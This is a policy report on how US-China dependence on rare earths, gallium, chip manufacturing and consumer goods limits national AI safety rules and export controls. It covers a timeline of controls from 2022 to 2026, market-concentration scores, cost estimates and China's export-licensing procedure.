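# Supply Chain Interdependence as a Constraint on National AI Safety Rules

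## How foreign supply can limit a country's AI rules

In 2025 a committee of US government departments approved trade restrictions on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that develops AI models. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had still not published them, and restrictions on more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as national security risks were also pending. Unnamed sources in Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) said the official in charge feared that new restrictions would escalate tensions with China.

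A country may have less freedom to regulate AI when it depends on supplies from the country its rules would hurt. China refines most of the world's rare earths, seventeen metals used in strong magnets and chipmaking, and American car, defence and chip companies need them. Chinese AI companies want chips that American firms design. Economists call this interdependence, meaning that each side would lose something if trade stopped, though not necessarily the same amount. It gives each government leverage, because it can change the other's decisions by threatening to withhold something. The Cold War offers little guidance here. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) points out that the American and Soviet economies were separate from the start, so neither government had much to withhold.

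An AI safety rule here means a legal requirement meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It may bind domestic developers, restrict foreign models, or limit a foreign country's access to computing power. Foreign supply affects these kinds of rules in quite different ways.

### Chips, models and export controls

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a huge number of simple calculations at the same time. Developers run thousands of them together in data centres and call the resulting processing power compute. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips, but most of the factories are in Asia. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst and critic of US chip policy, writes that logic chips (the kind that calculates) are made in Taiwan, South Korea and now Japan.

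An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from its parameters, a very long list of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the program's output fits a huge collection of examples. Many companies keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access through a website or an app. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters instead, as DeepSeek does with its main models. Anyone with enough hardware can then download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

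An export control is a rule that forbids companies to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, or requires them to get a licence first. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Its powers come from a 2018 law and also cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, as the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets out. A Malaysian company that resells an American chip to a Chinese buyer may therefore need an American licence. Lawyers call this extraterritorial control. China's Export Control Law of 2020 gives the Chinese government a similar power.

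The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that US suppliers may not sell controlled items to without a licence, which the department will probably refuse. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury decide who goes on it, and Commerce publishes their decisions. Commerce did not take this last step for DeepSeek. A listing would have cut the company off from American chips and software, but it would not have stopped anyone in the United States from using DeepSeek's models, since the list restricts only what Americans supply to a company.

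### Three kinds of rule

A government can limit a rival's compute, limit foreign models at home, or put duties on its own developers.

Governments have tried limits on a rival's compute more than any other kind. The latest American limit, from November 2026, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The obvious danger is direct retaliation, because the target loses something concrete, knows who took it, and may control something the other side needs. In December 2024, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) banned exports of several metals to the United States one day after the US government announced new chip controls.

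Supporters and critics of compute limits both cite the risk of losing a technical lead. Supporters want the limits in order to keep American models ahead. Triolo answers that the limits have pushed Chinese firms to build their own chips and chipmaking tools, and have deprived American companies of revenue, some of which they would have spent on research.

Limits on foreign models at home would include banning a Chinese model from government offices or banning it for everyone. The foreign developer loses users, and its government may respond as it would to any trade barrier, though how strongly is hard to predict. A developer that gives its model away earns little from downloads, so a ban may hurt its prestige more than its revenue. The ban also hurts companies in the country that imposes it, since those that built products on a cheap foreign model have to switch to a more expensive one while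 their competitors abroad do not. A ban on an open-weight model is also difficult to enforce once copies are in circulation.

A country might require its own developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, report accidents, or admit inspectors. These duties do not take sales from foreign companies, so a foreign supplier has little reason to hold back its minerals in response. This reasoning does not cover duties that also bind foreign firms selling in the country. Resistance comes from within the country, where opponents argue that rivals without such duties will catch up. The strength of that argument depends on how much one thinks a lead matters. Triolo describes a belief among US officials that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, will gain a decisive military advantage. He regards that advantage as theoretical. A delay of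 a few months will seem dangerous to someone who holds this belief, but mostly a business cost to someone who shares Triolo's doubts.

A shortage of rare earths gives a government a direct reason to hold back a chip control, but not to drop a testing requirement for American developers. The shortage could still affect that requirement indirectly. If mineral leverage forces the government to allow a rival more chips, the country's lead may shrink, and domestic requirements will then seem more burdensome.

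### Three kinds of dependence

Retaliation needs something to withhold. Three sorts of supply matter here, and they put pressure on different people.

Minerals are the clearest example. China accounts for 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). This makes gallium a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that buyers cannot quickly find another source. The small quantities involved are an advantage for a government seeking leverage. The Carnegie Endowment's analysts interpret China's choice of minor metals as an effort to hurt particular strategic industries without disrupting world commodity markets.

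Manufacturing dependence is reliance on foreign suppliers for finished parts. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers and cannot complete a car without. It finishes many of these chips in China. In autumn 2025, a dispute over control of the company interrupted exports of the chips from China, and carmakers began to run short. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) then granted exemptions for civilian use (WorldECR, *China grants export exemptions for Nexperia, suspends US critical minerals ban*, 2025).

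The third type is consumer goods, such as toys. In 2024, most of the toys that the United States imported came from China. Toys have no military use, so the pressure on the government comes from voters and retailers when a shortage or tariff raises prices. If China stopped selling toys, its factories would lose their customers, so that threat is less believable than a threat to stop selling gallium.

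### The main moves, October 2022 to December 2026

The United States and China imposed controls and counter-controls on each other from 2022 until October 2025, and have mostly kept a truce since. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met that month in Busan, South Korea, the US government suspended for a year its Affiliates Rule, which had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). China suspended the broad rare earth controls it had announced on 9 October, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Exporters of the three metals still needed licences (Mining Weekly, *China halts ban on gallium, germanium, antimony exports to US*, 2025).

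The United States and China extended their truce to 10 January 2027 when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *US-China Extend Trade Truce* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China confirmed on 9 November that the suspension of its October 2025 controls would last until that date. The pause on its gallium, germanium and antymony ban lasts until 27 January 2027, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), which reports the ministry's own announcement, although The Straits Times implied that this pause also ends on 10 January.

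The arrangement came under strain in November 2026. China threatened countermeasures over the new American rule on remote computing (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). Two days later, Trump and Xi met at a summit in Shenzhen, where they reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks but remained divided over trade (Scripps News, *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China*, 2026). BIS also added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List over the risk that they would divert advanced chips (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). One of the seven is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, and had not yet done so as of 5 December.

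| Date | Government | Move | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | US | Restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Triolo |
| Aug 2023 | China | Begins to require licences for gallium and germanium exports | Mining Weekly |
| Oct 2023 | US | Tightens the chip controls to catch redesigned Nvidia chips | Triolo |
| Oct 2023 | China | Adds graphite to the licensing list | Carnegie Endowment |
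| Dec 2023 | China | Bans exports of machinery for making rare earth magnets | Carnegie Endowment |
| Sept 2024 | China | Requires licences for antimony exports | Carnegie Endowment |
| 2 Dec 2024 | US | Announces further controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Carnegie Endowment |
| 3 Dec 2024 | China | Bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | Carnegie Endowment |
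| Jan 2025 | US | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Morrison Foerster |
| 4 Feb 2025 | China | Restricts tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum products after US tariffs | Carnegie Endowment |
| 4 Apr 2025 | China | Requires licences for seven rare earths and for magnets | Triolo |
| Apr 2025 | US | Requires licences for Nvidia's H20 and similar chips | Triolo |
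| May 2025 | US | Announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| 29 Sept 2025 | US | Brings the Affiliates Rule into force | Squire Patton Boggs |
| 9 Oct 2025 | China | Announces much wider rare earth controls | Pillsbury |
| Oct 2025 | Both | Trump and Xi meet in Busan and agree the truce | Squire Patton Boggs |
| 7 Nov 2025 | China | Suspends the 9 October controls until 10 Nov 2026 | Pillsbury |
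| 9 Nov 2025 | China | Suspends the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 Nov 2026 | Mining Weekly; WorldECR |
| 10 Nov 2025 | US | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for one year | Squire Patton Boggs |
| By late Feb 2026 | US | Sets conditions for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, with none yet approved | Triolo |
| May 2026 | Both | Trump and Xi hold a summit | The Straits Times |
| Sept 2026 | Both | Extend the truce to 10 Jan 2027 | Open Magazine |
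| 9 Nov 2026 | US | Extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 Jan 2027 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 9 Nov 2026 | China | Extends the suspension of its October 2025 controls to 10 Jan 2027 | AsiaOne |
| 17 Nov 2026 | China | Warns of countermeasures over the rule on remote computing | EconoTimes |
| 19 Nov 2026 | US | Brings that rule into force and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
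| 19 Nov 2026 | Both | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Scripps News |
| 24 Nov 2026 | China | Extends the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 Jan 2027 | Wang |
| 25 Nov 2026 | US | Adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List | Bot Mutiny |
| Dec 2026 | Both | Trump and Xi due to meet at the G20 in Florida; no meeting as of 5 Dec | The Straits Times |

### Security, safety and commerce

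Most of these measures mix security, safety and commercial aims, and the governments rarely separate them. They usually cite national security. Preventing harm from AI systems themselves is mostly a side effect, because a country that cannot get the chips cannot train a dangerous model with them. Even the restrictions on DeepSeek followed this pattern. US officials accused the company of helping China's military and of trying to get American chips through shell companies. These are security complaints, and they would apply even if its models were safe.

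The commercial aims are often stated openly. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the remote computing rule as a protection for national security and, in the same sentence, said it was committed to spreading American technology around the world "for legitimate commercial purposes." Former officials disagree about the aims of the older controls. Triolo counts preserving an American lead among their goals, but notes that Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, denies they were designed for that.

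China's Export Control Law allows countermeasures against any country that harms China's "national security or interest" by abusing export controls, a phrase broad enough to cover a trade dispute. According to EY (2025), Trump's November 2025 order lowering tariffs on Chinese goods cited China's promises on rare earths and on its treatment of American chip companies, along with a promise to buy soybeans, sorghum and logs.

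## How much countries depend on foreign minerals, manufacturing and goods

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how close a market comes to being a chokepoint. They square each supplier's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100 × 100, or 10,000. A market split 90 to 10 between two suppliers scores 8,100 + 100 = 8,200, while one split evenly between two scores 5,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it, so a market that scores 8,200 is about as concentrated as one with 1.2 equal-sized suppliers. American competition authorities regard a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

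The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the layers of AI supply as of July 2026. Three of these layers are stages of chipmaking. Lithography machines print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, high-bandwidth memory is fast memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit.

| Layer | Largest supplier | Score |
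|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | about 10,000 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Graphite processing | China, 93% | 8,649 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), 90% | 8,100 |
| Cobalt refining | China, 79% | 6,241 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | Three American firms, 63% together | 1,410 |
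| Use of AI models | Largest firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

China leads in every mineral covered here, while companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States lead in the stages of chip production and in cloud computing.

### What the scores leave out

Many sources group small suppliers together as "others". Akimitsu counts these suppliers in the market total but does not square their share, so each score is a minimum. The score for rare-earth processing is 90 squared, or 8,100, and it would rise only to 8,200 if one other country did all the remaining processing. In markets like this, the index adds almost no information beyond the leader's share and is mainly useful for comparing them with markets that have many suppliers.

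The scores for models and cloud computing are based on weaker data. The model score uses one day's usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and the cloud score uses revenue instead of computing capacity.

The table also mixes scores by company with scores by country. The development of leading AI models scores around 490 by company for 2025, but about 5,539 by country for the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The cloud market would also score higher by country. Its three largest firms are all American and together hold 63% of the market, so its score would be at least 63 squared, or 3,969. That figure is more relevant than the company score of 1,410 to a government outside the United States that worries about losing access to computing.

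Mineral supply is most concentrated at the refining stage. Congo mines 73 per cent of the world's cobalt, but China, with 1.3 per cent of the reserves, refines 79 per cent of it. Bauxite deposits around the world contain gallium, which refiners recover as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Akimitsu concludes that countries built this concentration rather than inheriting it from geology, so others can build refining capacity too, although slowly.

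A country's share of world output does not directly show how much other countries depend on it, because it uses some of that output itself. *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions* (Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, corrects for this by assuming that China consumes 60 per cent of world output at each stage of production. China refines 95 per cent of the metal from heavy rare earths, the scarcer group that includes dysprosium and terbium. On that assumption, the rest of the world needs 40 of every 100 units but makes only 5, so it depends on China for the other 35, or 87.5 per cent of its needs. By the same calculation, it does not depend on China for light rare earths at the mining stage.

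China also depends on foreign minerals. Myanmar supplied 52 per cent of its rare-earth raw material imports in the first ten months of 2025, according to *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026). After rebels seized mines there and put a levy on exports, shipments to China in March 2025 were 89 per cent lower than a year earlier.

### Why price is a poor guide to danger

Suppose an input accounts for $1 of the $1,000 it costs to make a product. If the input's price rises tenfold, the product costs $1,009 to make, an increase of 0.9 per cent. If the manufacturer cannot get the input at any price, it cannot make the product.

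Akimitsu's general rule is that a small percentage rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. Gallium's share of a chip's cost is close to zero, so even a large price rise hardly matters to the chipmaker, and the danger is losing the supply.

A tripling of rare-earth prices would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car, according to the *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy supply. But rare earths make up around 40 per cent of the cost of a permanent magnet, so the same price rise would hurt the magnet maker far more than the carmaker. The IEA also reports that gallium costs around five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. These price gaps are evidence of scarcity, but they are a poor guide to how close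 a factory is to stopping production.

Akimitsu's argument leaves out that buyers also have some protection when a mineral is a tiny share of their costs. A chipmaker that spends almost nothing on gallium can afford to outbid other users, and high prices attract middlemen. After China began to restrict exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, American consumption of the two metals hardly changed through 2024, partly because shipments went through third countries, according to *Global implications of export controls on rare earths*, a European Central Bank (ECB) paper by Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues. The danger Akimitsu describes arises when supply is cut off so completely or suddenly that buyers cannot obtain the mineral even by paying more.

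### Dependence through intermediate goods

A country can import no rare earths from China and still depend on Chinese supply, because the metals arrive inside other goods. The ECB (2025) reported that China supplies 70 per cent of the euro area's rare-earth imports. European companies also depend on China indirectly when they buy American products that contain rare earths, because the United States gets 80 per cent of its rare earths from China.

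Trade statistics can hide a country's dependence on foreign minerals. The United States has had a trade surplus with China in rare-earth compounds, but Aguilar and colleagues explain that its exports were mostly mixed, low-purity material. It relied on China for the separated, high-purity oxides needed to make magnets.

Klimek, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries*, traced rare-earth supply links through 168 product groups from 2007 to 2023. They asked a language model which goods go into which others, and kept a link only if countries that imported more of one good also tended to export more of the other. Countries relied on fewer suppliers for intermediate goods, such as magnets, advanced ceramics and phosphors (materials that glow in lamps and screens), than for rare-earth products as a whole. China's dependence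 was low at every stage, while the United States and the European Union were considerably more dependent.

The study also found that countries that got intermediate goods, directly or indirectly, from politically unstable suppliers were less likely to become strong exporters of the finished products a decade later. This is a correlation across countries, and other weaknesses may explain part of it. It still suggests that opening a mine will not remove a country's dependence if the ore has to go to China to be made into magnets.

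### What AI hardware needs

AI data centres depend on Chinese minerals mostly through the equipment around their processors and the factories that make those processors. The processors themselves are silicon and contain no magnets.

Hard drives, cooling fans and pumps use permanent magnets. Bogmans and colleagues estimated from 2017 American data that makers of computer storage devices spent 0.21 per cent of their input budget on rare-earth magnets, and that chipmakers spent 0.09 per cent of theirs on rare earths. Chipmakers use cerium compounds to polish silicon wafers, and a layer of yttrium oxide to protect the walls of the machines that etch circuits with corrosive gas. The price of yttrium in Europe rose by as much as 4,400 per cent in 2025.

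Gallium compounds are used in power converters and in the lasers that send data between servers. Germanium is used in optical fibre and light detectors, and erbium, a rare earth, amplifies signals in long cables. Of all minerals, these metals come closest to being a chokepoint for computing. The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimated that makers of semiconductor devices would bear more than 40 per cent of the American loss if imports of gallium and germanium fell.

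For transformers and circuit boards, countries depend on foreign manufacturing more than on foreign minerals. Copper accounts for 10 to 15 per cent of a transformer's price, according to the IEA. China refines 48 per cent of the world's copper, but recycling supplies about a third of what the world uses, and no country holds more than a fifth of the ore. Printed circuit boards, the panels that hold and connect chips, are a harder case because China is the largest producer and the same industry serves AI servers, washing machines and cars. In the United States, waiting for electricity may delay a data centre longer than waiting for any of these parts. New power plants there typically wait about five years for a grid connection, according to figures Akimitsu cites.

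All this is a small part of what China could disrupt. In 2017, American makers of light trucks bought about $178 million of rare earths and magnets, while makers of chips and related devices bought about $17 million. Missiles need samarium magnets that stay strong when hot, and electric cars and wind turbines need dysprosium and terbium. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would be at risk if China enforced its October 2025 controls in full, including more than $3 trillion in the car industry. Cars, other transport and electronics make up almost 85 per cent of that production, according to *Study*, a news item from the National Association of Manufacturers, an American industry group. The remaining production, worth roughly $1 trillion, includes weapons and energy, although some AI hardware must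 also fall under electronics.

An economy's overall dependence on foreign supplies gives a rival more leverage than the AI industry's dependence alone. A government that restricts chip exports has to answer to carmakers that have never bought an AI processor, and a rival can put pressure on those carmakers without cutting the supply of minerals to data centres. Finding another source of gallium would therefore make the supply of computing hardware more secure, but it would not give the government much more freedom to act.

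### Stocks, substitutes and new refineries

A supply cut-off can hurt a country for years because its stocks run out in months, while substitutes take years and new refineries usually take even longer.

Western companies hold enough rare earths for two or three months, or up to six by some press estimates, according to Aguilar and colleagues. Carmakers have especially small reserves, which is partly why some of them had to stop production within weeks of China's April 2025 licensing rules. The same paper cites estimates that a new refinery takes about five years to reach full production and a new mine takes eight.

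Specialised equipment adds to the delay. Only one company outside China supplies the machines for a patented process that makes magnets more heat-resistant, and these machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. The IEA notes that refining gallium to the purity chipmakers need also relies on one or two equipment suppliers.

Substitutes exist for some uses, but they usually perform worse. A ferrite magnet, which contains no rare earths, has about a tenth of the strength of the best rare-earth magnet, so a motor that uses one has to be bigger. Recyclers collect fewer than 5 per cent of old magnets. Akimitsu finds no significant substitute for gallium, but its supply may be the easiest to rebuild, because existing alumina refineries could recover it with added equipment and no new mine. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese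 metal arrived.

Companies can use less of a metal more easily than they can replace it. The US Department of Energy estimated that doubling the price would cut the amount of heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43 per cent. Complete replacement takes longer. Hitachi showed a motor without rare earths in 2012, about two years after China restricted exports to Japan. A government whose supply is cut off can expect the worst effects between the third month and roughly the second year.

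### What a cut-off would cost

Published estimates range from about $1 billion a year for one country to $6.5 trillion for the world outside China, mostly because they measure different things.

The IEA's $6.5 trillion is the value of production that depends on the controlled materials, not a forecast of lost output, since companies would ration, substitute and smuggle. Bogmans and colleagues explain why such totals mislead. In the United States, 34 of 405 industries use rare earths, and together they added $155 billion of value in 2017, or 0.8 per cent of GDP. Counting all of that as lost overstates the damage because it assumes that nobody can adapt, but it also understates the damage because it ignores those industries' suppliers and customers.

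Their own model traces how goods move from one industry to the next. They assume a lasting 80 per cent cut in all rare-earth supplies, including magnets, and almost no ability to substitute in the first year. Under these assumptions, Japan loses 1.8 per cent of GDP, the United States 1.5 per cent and Germany 1.2 per cent, and American car output falls by 9 per cent. With the flexibility that companies have after five years or more, the average loss shrinks to 0.006 per cent. How easily companies can replace rare earths with other inputs accounts for 97 per cent of the difference between the two cases. The ranking of the countries is less certain, because Germany loses 2.1 per cent and the United States still loses 1.5 per cent when the researchers measure the change in real output instead. They also assume that each industry uses rare earths as intensively in every country as it does in the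 United States.

Aguilar and colleagues tested a milder case, which they consider more plausible, where China keeps its exports at the reduced level of April and May 2025 for 18 months. That would exhaust stocks before customers had time to switch suppliers permanently. American output falls by 0.3 to 0.6 per cent in this case, compared with about 2 per cent under a near-total ban with very little substitution.

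The simplest of their three models shows why the severity of a ban matters so much. It has two inputs, rare earths and everything else, with rare earths taking 0.03 per cent of spending. The elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another, is only 0.1. If a fraction r of the usual supply still arrives, output falls to (0.0003 × r⁻⁹ + 0.9997)^(−1/9) of its normal level. Losing a fifth of the supply cuts output by 0.02 per cent, and losing half cuts it by about 1.6 per cent. Losing four-fifths would cut output by about half, which is not believable. The formula gives this result because it treats the whole country as one factory in which everything needs rare earths, whereas Bogmans and colleagues confine the direct damage to the industries that use them.

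The smallest loss estimates are averages over disruptions that will probably not happen. In *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025) modelled more than 1,200 cases in which one country stops supplying one mineral to the United States for a year. They multiplied each loss by its probability, and the largest expected loss was nearly $4.5 billion. In an example from the US Department of the Interior, a rhodium cut-off would cost $64 billion but has a probability of 3.9 per cent, so the expected loss is about $2.5 billion. Economists at the bank Macquarie estimated a loss of more than $1 billion a year from China's controls on gallium and four rare earths, according to The Northern Miner's *China minerals curb could cost US GDP $1B*.

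Expected losses are useful for deciding how much to spend on stockpiles, but they are the wrong measure for a government that has just received a threat, because a cut-off is no longer unlikely. The $64 billion figure is more useful to that government, as are estimates like those of Bogmans and colleagues, which assume that supplies of many minerals stop at once.

Using the same method, Aguilar and colleagues estimate that tighter American controls on semiconductors would reduce China's output by less than 0.1 per cent. But GDP is a poor measure of the damage, because chip controls are meant to slow a particular kind of computing and could succeed without any visible effect on the Chinese economy.

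### Consumer goods and the tariff exemption of April 2025

The argument about cost shares is reversed for consumer goods, because an imported phone is nearly the whole product the shop sells rather than a tiny input to something else. Its price therefore matters a great deal. A 125 per cent tariff on a phone that enters the country at $400 adds $500 to its cost.

The US government faced this problem in April 2025, when it raised its "reciprocal" tariff on Chinese goods to 125 per cent. On 11 April, a presidential memorandum exempted smartphones, computers, chips and chipmaking machines, backdated to 5 April. A separate 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods still applied. Two days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the exempted products would face new semiconductor tariffs instead.

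The American government removed its own tariff from the products whose prices voters and companies would notice most, even though China had not threatened to stop selling phones. Phone buyers may not have been the only concern, since the exemption also covered servers used in AI data centres. Either way, dependence on Chinese factories limited what the United States was willing to do to China. If China cut off a mineral and the United States wanted to respond with tariffs, Washington would have to decide again whether to include phones and computers.

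## How China uses export licences as leverage

Most of China's mineral controls require a licence for each sale instead of forbidding sales altogether. The government can therefore tighten or loosen supply without announcing anything, by changing how quickly officials at the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) approve applications.

### From listing to decision

The licensing procedure comes from the *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), issued by the State Council, the executive branch of China's government. The regulation took effect on 1 December 2024 and covers dual-use items, meaning goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses.

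MOFCOM can add a material to its control list or impose a temporary control, which lasts up to two years and can be extended twice, for a total of six years. Either way, every Chinese exporter of that material needs a licence, and customs officers hold any shipment that arrives without one.

The exporter must apply for the licence, sending MOFCOM the sales contract, a technical description of the goods, and documents showing who the end user is and what the goods are for. MOFCOM can also demand a certificate from the end user's own government. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the goods on without MOFCOM's permission. In practice the buyer supplies much of this paperwork. Zhou (2026), in a briefing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists incomplete or inconsistent documents among the most common causes of delay.

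Officials have 45 working days to decide on an application. The count starts only when MOFCOM accepts the application, and it stops while officials consult experts or inspect the exporter or end user. If a sale could significantly affect national security, the application goes to the State Council, and sometimes also to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The regulation sets no deadline for those cases, so they can take many months.

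An ordinary licence allows one shipment to one end user within a year. An exporter with regular customers, a record of controlled sales and its own compliance system can apply for a general licence, which allows repeated shipments for up to three years. If the end user changes, the exporter has to apply again.

### Why a delay can be enough

Even if MOFCOM meets its deadline, a first application can take nine weeks, during which a Western company with a typical stock of rare earths would use up most of it. Arcesati and Junusova (2025) of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, argue in *Beijing’s rare-earths export licensing system* that delays can temporarily disrupt European production as effectively as refusals.

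A slow licence is also much harder for other governments to challenge than a published restriction. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about China's published export quotas and duties on rare earths. The WTO ruled against China, and its appeal judges upheld the ruling in 2014, as Sanderson recounts. Arcesati and Junusova point out that a pending application lets Beijing deny any political motive.

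Delays are also easy to reverse. China's rare-earth exports were 5.7 per cent lower in May 2025 than a year earlier and 60.3 per cent higher in June, according to *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore university institute. The rebound followed talks in London between American and Chinese officials. The commentary attributes part of the swing to exporters getting used to the new procedure, and part to officials tightening and then easing their reviews.

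It is hard to tell how much of the delay was deliberate. In September 2025 European companies polled by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China reported that China had approved only 19 of the 141 licences they had applied for, according to Table.Media's *Survey* (2025). Magnet exports to Europe had already recovered by then, so the poll may have drawn mostly companies with problems. Porylo's *China Export Controls Concerning* reports a second poll, in which 40 per cent of companies had waited longer than the official limit and 40 per cent had seen delivery times grow by more than two months. MOFCOM replied that it had consistently approved compliant civilian applications in good time, according to China Daily, a state newspaper.

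MOFCOM had a small licensing team at first and has since hired more staff, which supports the explanation that delays came from a staff shortage. But Arcesati and Junusova found that Volkswagen's suppliers were among the first to get approvals, while defence contractors and smaller technology firms waited longer and received many refusals. A control on dual-use goods would be expected to affect defence contractors, so the treatment of the smaller technology firms is better evidence that officials were choosing whom to help.

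### What the applications reveal about buyers

MOFCOM learns from these files which foreign factories use which materials, in what products and quantities. Exporters to Europe have to describe in technical detail how the buyer will use the material. One Chinese company, Innuovo Technology, stated in its application that its magnets were for European wind turbines. According to Sanderson, German carmakers had to provide a letter with each batch of magnets promising not to use them for military purposes.

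Officials also decide how much each company receives, and they no longer tolerate stockpiling. This keeps buyers from building reserves against the next delay.

Sanderson argues that China now understands Western dependence better than many Western companies understand their own supply chains. An official who wanted to pressure a particular government could use the files to find the factories that would run short first, though there is no public evidence that officials have done this. Some companies worry more about trade secrets, and 11 per cent of those in the chamber's second poll were concerned about disclosing sensitive intellectual property, according to Daily Sabah's *EU firms look for new suppliers amid China's export checks*. The European Commission has had to gather its own information by asking companies to record their licence requests and any problems on an online platform.

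### The controls of December 2024 and April 2025

In a notice of 3 December 2024, MOFCOM banned sales of any dual-use item to American military users or for American military purposes, according to Pillsbury. It also told officials to refuse, in principle, applications to export gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States, and to check graphite exports more strictly. China has suspended these instructions to officials but not the military ban.

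The April 2025 controls did the most damage to factories, and China has never suspended them. They require a licence to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium or yttrium to any country. They cover the metals, their oxides, alloys and compounds, and magnets that contain some of these elements. Neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in most magnets, are exempt. But the heat-resistant magnets in electric car motors also contain dysprosium or terbium, so they need a licence.

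After the Busan summit, the US government announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to supply American users. Pillsbury noted that MOFCOM's own announcements did not mention these licences. China issued the first streamlined licences in December 2025, for the carmaker Ford.

Sanderson expects China to keep the April controls whatever it concedes in trade talks. He suggests they may also have a domestic purpose, since MOFCOM imposed them a month after the fighting in Myanmar cut China's supply of heavy rare earths. Licences let China keep scarce metals for its own magnet makers and sell the finished magnets abroad.

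### The October 2025 rules and the 0.1 per cent test

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM issued six notices. They added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the controlled rare earths, and restricted exports of processing equipment, battery materials and industrial diamonds. They also barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare-earth projects without permission. The most far-reaching, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), applied to goods made outside China.

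Under this notice, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to send certain goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. Suppose a $30,000 product contains $30 of Chinese dysprosium:

30 ÷ 30,000 = 0.001 = 0.1 per cent

The product is exactly on the threshold and needs a licence. With $29 of dysprosium the share would be 0.097 per cent and it would not. (A model declaration attached to the notice refers to content of "more than 0.1%", which would exempt the $30 case, but the notice's first article is clear that 0.1 per cent is enough.)

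The share depends on which product is exported. If the $30 of dysprosium is in a $300 motor, it makes up 10 per cent of the motor's value, so a supplier that exports the motor needs a licence. If another company builds the motor into a $60,000 machine, the share falls to 0.05 per cent, and the machine could be exported without a licence.

The test is also narrower than the percentage suggests. Only the value of the seven rare earths put under export control in April counts, and only in certain forms, so neodymium is excluded. The test applies to magnets, to parts and modules that contain them, and to sputtering targets, which are blocks of material that chipmakers use to coat silicon wafers with thin films. A separate clause has no minimum value and covers listed goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare-earth technology.

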